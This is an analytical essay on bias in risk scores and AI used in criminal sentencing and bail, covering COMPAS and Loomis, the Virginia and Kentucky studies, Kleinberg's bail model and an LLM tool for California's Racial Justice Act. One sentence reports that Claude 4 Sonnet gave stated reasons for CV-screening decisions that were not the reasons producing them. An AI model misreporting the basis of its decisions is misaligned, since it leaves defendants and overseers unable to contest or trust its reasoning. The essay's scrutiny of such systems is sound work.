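Nobody records the correct sentence for a crime, so builders usually train sentencing models on the sentences that judges gave, and auditors count any departure from those sentences as an error. Hu and colleagues measured language models against Chinese judgments in this way. If the judges were biased, a model scores better by copying their bias.

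Suppose 20 months is the right sentence for a certain kind of burglary, but judges gave 24 months to members of group A and 20 months to members of group B. Suppose also that the groups are the same size.

| Model | Sentence for A | Sentence for B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judges | 24 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives everyone the right sentence | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

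The fair model looks less accurate overall, and its accuracy looks unequal across groups because all its apparent errors concern group A. A paired test would favour this model because its decisions don't depend on group. But a model that gave everyone 60 months would also pass that test.

Past sentences still show how serious courts consider burglary to be compared with fraud, and people who commit similar crimes have a claim to similar sentences. The US Sentencing Commission started from average past sentences when it wrote the first federal guidelines, which took effect in 1987. It then deliberately departed from some of those averages, for example by raising sentences for white-collar crime. The commission had legal authority to do this and explained it publicly. A developer who corrects past sentences in a training set makes the same kind of choice without that authority. *A Primer on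 the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* warns that the size of any such correction reflects the developers' assumptions. A court would need to know those assumptions.

A better benchmark is possible but expensive. Several judges could independently sentence a sample of old cases from files with names, race and neighbourhood removed. The average of their sentences would be free of some biases, though not of any that the police had already written into the file.

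### Which facts should count

Most tests for bias hold the legally relevant facts fixed and check whether decisions still differ between groups. Someone first has to decide which facts are relevant, and prior record is the hardest case. Courts almost everywhere treat it as relevant, and it predicts re-arrest well, but it also depends on whom the police were watching.

Suppose two men have committed the same offences throughout their lives, but police caught one four times and the other twice. Each earlier conviction adds three months to a sentence, so the first man now serves six months more than the second. An auditor who controls for prior record finds no disparity, while one who doesn't finds the six-month difference, and both have calculated correctly. The first man's four convictions may all be accurate, but the difference is unfair because the second man's record is missing two convictions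 for the same conduct.

The law professor Sandra Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem is prediction itself, because any method that uses an unequal past to forecast the future will carry the inequality forward, whether it is a formula or a judge's intuition. She therefore thinks that deleting inputs linked to race, equalising the outputs and abandoning algorithms are superficial remedies at best. She wants lawmakers to specify which risks matter. In her view, the state shouldn't detain people for a risk that nobody can measure without racial distortion, and it should respond to other risks with support instead of detention whenever possible.

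This is persuasive for bail, where the decision rests on a forecast. It settles less about sentencing, because many people think a repeat offender deserves more punishment whatever he does next. For them a prior record adds to blame, so a better forecast wouldn't change how much it should count.

Age poses the opposite problem, because a model that uses it accurately to predict reoffending can recommend longer sentences for young people, whom judges usually treat more leniently.

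### Being judged on one's own case

Even when its inputs are accurate, a risk score describes people who resemble the defendant. Eric Loomis raised this objection in a Wisconsin case. Prosecutors in La Crosse had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

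Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check the formula's accuracy because it was secret, that his sentence wasn't individualized because the score rested on group data, and that the score took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but put conditions on the use of such scores.

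Loomis's objection to the use of group data had support from the makers of COMPAS, whose guide says that risk assessment doesn't predict what an individual will do. Wisconsin's corrections department adds that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court answered that a score is one of many pieces of information, and that more information helps a judge fit the sentence to the person. It conceded that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem.

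Under the ruling, a judge may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. The score can't be the deciding factor in that assessment. A judge may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must state these limits, along with five warnings:

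1. The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher-risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
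5. The makers designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to apply together. For someone who might get probation, deciding whether they can live safely in the community largely decides whether they go to prison. Loomis's judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this because the judge said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without the score, and because Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other reasons were enough. Such an assurance is a weak safeguard, because a judge can't reliably know how he would have decided without a score he has already seen. And if the score didn't affect the decision, there was no point in providing it.

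Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

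Taken alone, the objection to group data is too broad. It would also rule out a judge's expectation that a man will fail on parole because he has failed five times before, since that also generalises from other people. Loomis had a stronger complaint, which was that he couldn't contest how the formula used his answers. His report listed 21 questions with his answers, so he could correct a wrong number of arrests. But he couldn't show that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because he didn't know the weight.

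A language model will give reasons for any decision, and a defendant on appeal can answer only those stated reasons. But they may not be the reasons that produced the decision, as Karvonen and Marks found when Claude 4 Sonnet screened CVs.

Even a useful score reveals little about one person. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a study of Virginia's courts, found that predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a score divides defendants into two equal groups, and courts later convict 19% of the higher-risk group and 9% of the lower-risk group of a new felony. The higher-risk group is about twice as likely to reoffend, which is worth knowing. But the score explains only about 2% of the variation, and 81% of the higher-risk group have no new felony conviction.

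### What judges do with a score

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of the state's nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and in July 2002 courts statewide began using a score to choose them. If a person convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offence scores below a cut-off, the sentencing form recommends an alternative punishment, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

To find out whether judges responded, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who differ in little except the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all the people recommended for diversion received it.

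The study compared the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for ineligible ones over the same period. The score had no net effect on incarceration, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges' leniency towards the young explains part of this. The table shows how the score changed the treatment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones, along with a simulated estimate of the change if judges had followed every recommendation.

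| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

A judge who departs from a score may therefore have a different aim rather than be predicting badly. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance with the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

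Use of the score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, though the data couldn't exclude a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score, because Black defendants had higher scores and because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. An auditor who tested only the score could find the difference in scores but not the difference in how judges responded to them.

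Kentucky gives clearer evidence of how judges respond to advice. The state has used risk scores before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and in 2011 it became one of the first to require judges to consider them (The Intercept, 2020). The 2011 law also recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Because the scoring method stayed the same, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could estimate the effect of the recommendation by comparing those defendants with high-risk ones before and after the change.

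The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who got no money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by 9.4 points. Before the law took effect, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, whatever the defendant's race.

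This can happen even if no judge treats two defendants differently. In an invented example, two counties have 1,000 defendants each, all with the same score.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 950 | 50 | 20 points |
| County 2 | 600 | 400 | 8 points |

Across both counties, lenient bail rises by 15.4 points for white defendants and 9.3 points for Black defendants. The score is identical for everyone, so a test of the model would find nothing wrong.

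The racial result needs some caution because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), leaves race out of its abstract and conclusion. It also allows for the possibility that some judges looked at risk levels only because the new law made them. The recommendation still increased lenient bail by 30–40% among people near the cut-off.

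Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts part of the blame from the judge to its designers if a released defendant commits a crime. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders fits this theory. It authorised only longer sentences, but average sentences fell after its introduction, perhaps because a low score protected lenient judges from criticism. This protection has a limited effect, however. In an earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance in Kentucky would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

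Both states' results depend on the assumption that nothing else changed for only one group of defendants. A randomised trial does not need this assumption. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reported early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). In 1,891 cases, they randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a simple pretrial score. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, widening an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences.

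The last finding is weaker than it sounds. If a quarter of defendants get cash bail and half of all defendants are white, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of about 5.6 percentage points. For the same chance of detecting a difference between the effects on white and non-white defendants, that difference has to be about 11 points, so the trial could miss a gap as large as Kentucky's, which was 8 points.

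### The case for using models anyway

The New York bail study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull showed that judges aren't neutral when they decide without a model's scores. A flawed model might therefore still be an improvement on judges deciding alone.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove the impossibility theorem on risk scores, and four colleagues. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), they trained a model on several hundred thousand New York bail cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, without using race as an input. In their simulation, the model could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. Most of the benefit remained when they required the model to jail no larger a share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

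Part of their method deals well with selective labels. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, and the court assigns cases almost at random. The researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and remove the 10 the model rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. All of these defendants were in fact released, so their outcomes are known. If 12 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 15 of the 80 the strict judges released, the model has done better than the strict judges at the same release rate.

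The headline figures also count people whom judges jailed but the model would release. Nobody knows what those people would have done if released, so Kleinberg and his colleagues estimated it from released defendants with similar files. If judges had noticed something in the courtroom that wasn't in the file, the estimates would be too favourable. The researchers checked how large such errors would have to be to erase the gains, and concluded that the gains were robust.

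The New York simulation makes a bigger assumption, which is that the model's choices would take effect. Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, and in Dane County the score hardly changed decisions. The simulation also counts it as an error when a judge releases a risky 19-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that counting such releases as errors led earlier research to overestimate judges' mistakes. The New York results are good evidence that judges predict badly enough for a model to help, but they don't reliably show what a court will gain by buying one.

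In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), a less encouraging follow-up to the Dane County trial, Imai and several co-authors found that the score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions, and that following it automatically would generally have been worse than letting the judge decide alone. This result and the New York one can both be right, because the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts, while the New York model was far more elaborate.

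*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) argues that a model is easier to audit for discrimination than a judge is. A judge can't reliably explain why she detained someone, and nobody can show her the same defendant a thousand times with one detail changed. An auditor can run that test on a model, and can also examine its training data and the outcome its builders chose to predict. This is right, and most of the tests covered so far would be impossible on a person, but it holds only if auditors have access to the model and its training data. In Loomis's case the formula was a trade secret, and the court knew less about COMPAS than it could have learned about a judge from her published reasons. A court that wants this advantage has to insist on disclosure when it buys the model.

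### Statistics in a defendant's hands

The same kind of evidence can help a defendant if the law allows it. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia death sentence despite a study showing that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court required proof of intentional discrimination in the defendant's own case.

California rejected that rule for its own courts in the Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lawmakers later extended to past convictions. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes two ways to use statistics to show a violation of the Act. A defendant can show that prosecutors in the county sought more severe charges against people of one race than against people of other races in similar situations, or that courts there imposed more severe sentences on them. The defendant must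 first present facts that indicate a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. The defendant can then ask prosecutors for their data, and must finally prove the claim at a hearing.

The Act also partly addresses the problem of prior records. A record can be relevant in deciding who is in a similar situation, but the court must consider any evidence from the defence that racially biased policing may have affected it. The statistical routes concern outcomes, so a defendant could in principle use them whether the disparity came from judges' habits or from a risk score.

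A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. Two of the claims failed because the court rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not naming individuals whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct, even though the law was written for group statistics.

Most defendants also can't afford to hire a statistician. Komarla built a free tool, Redo.io, that searches 95,000 California prison records for comparable cases. Ordinary software calculates the disparities, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, drafts a report that explains them. Komarla tested 30 of these reports. People with university training in statistics and a second run of GPT-5-mini graded each one from 0 to 1.

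| What the report had to do | Human grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blame systemic factors, not inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| State the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Explain p-values | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Reconcile different statistical measures | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explain what the sample size implies (odds ratio) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The low grades concern the points an opposing expert would attack first. Suppose 60 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants receive a longer sentence for using a gun. The relative risk is 60/40 = 1.5, but the odds ratio is (60 × 60)/(40 × 40) = 2.25. If the numbers were 6 and 4 in 100, the relative risk would still be 1.5, but the odds ratio would be only 1.53. Describing an odds ratio of 2.25 as "2.25 times as likely" is wrong. The Supreme Court made this mistake in *McCleskey*, where it described an odds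 ratio of 4.3 as a difference in likelihood.

Small samples can also leave results inconclusive. In one report on drug crimes, the odds ratio for Black compared with white people was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.38. Those data are consistent with a large disparity in either direction.

The prompt had told the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors, which makes the perfect grade in the first row less impressive. That instruction is also risky, because a difference in sentences doesn't by itself show what caused it, and a prosecutor could fairly object to a report that names a cause without evidence. The records cover only people who went to prison, so they can't show whether courts more often gave white defendants probation for the same crime. Komarla recommends that a lawyer check every report before filing it, which seems the least a court should expect. A newer or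 larger model may well write better reports, but the records would still leave out people who weren't sent to prison.

### Rules for judges who use AI

Courts have begun to regulate their own use of language models. Under a California rule in force since September 2025, any court that allows generative AI must have a policy on it. The policy must forbid uses that unlawfully discriminate or have a disparate impact by race, sex and other characteristics, and require users to take reasonable steps to remove biased content. A companion standard gives judges similar advice for their work on cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, warns that a model's answers will reflect the errors and biases in its training data, and that judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI to make judgments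 without first consulting the public.

These rules mostly rely on a judge to notice bias while reading a draft. A judge may catch an insulting phrase or a stereotype this way, but can't catch a model that suggests 42 months for one group and 40 for another, because either sentence looks reasonable by itself. To find that pattern, a court would have to keep the model's suggestions and compare them across many defendants, or run paired tests before any judge used the model. Neither the California rule nor the English guidance requires a court to do either.
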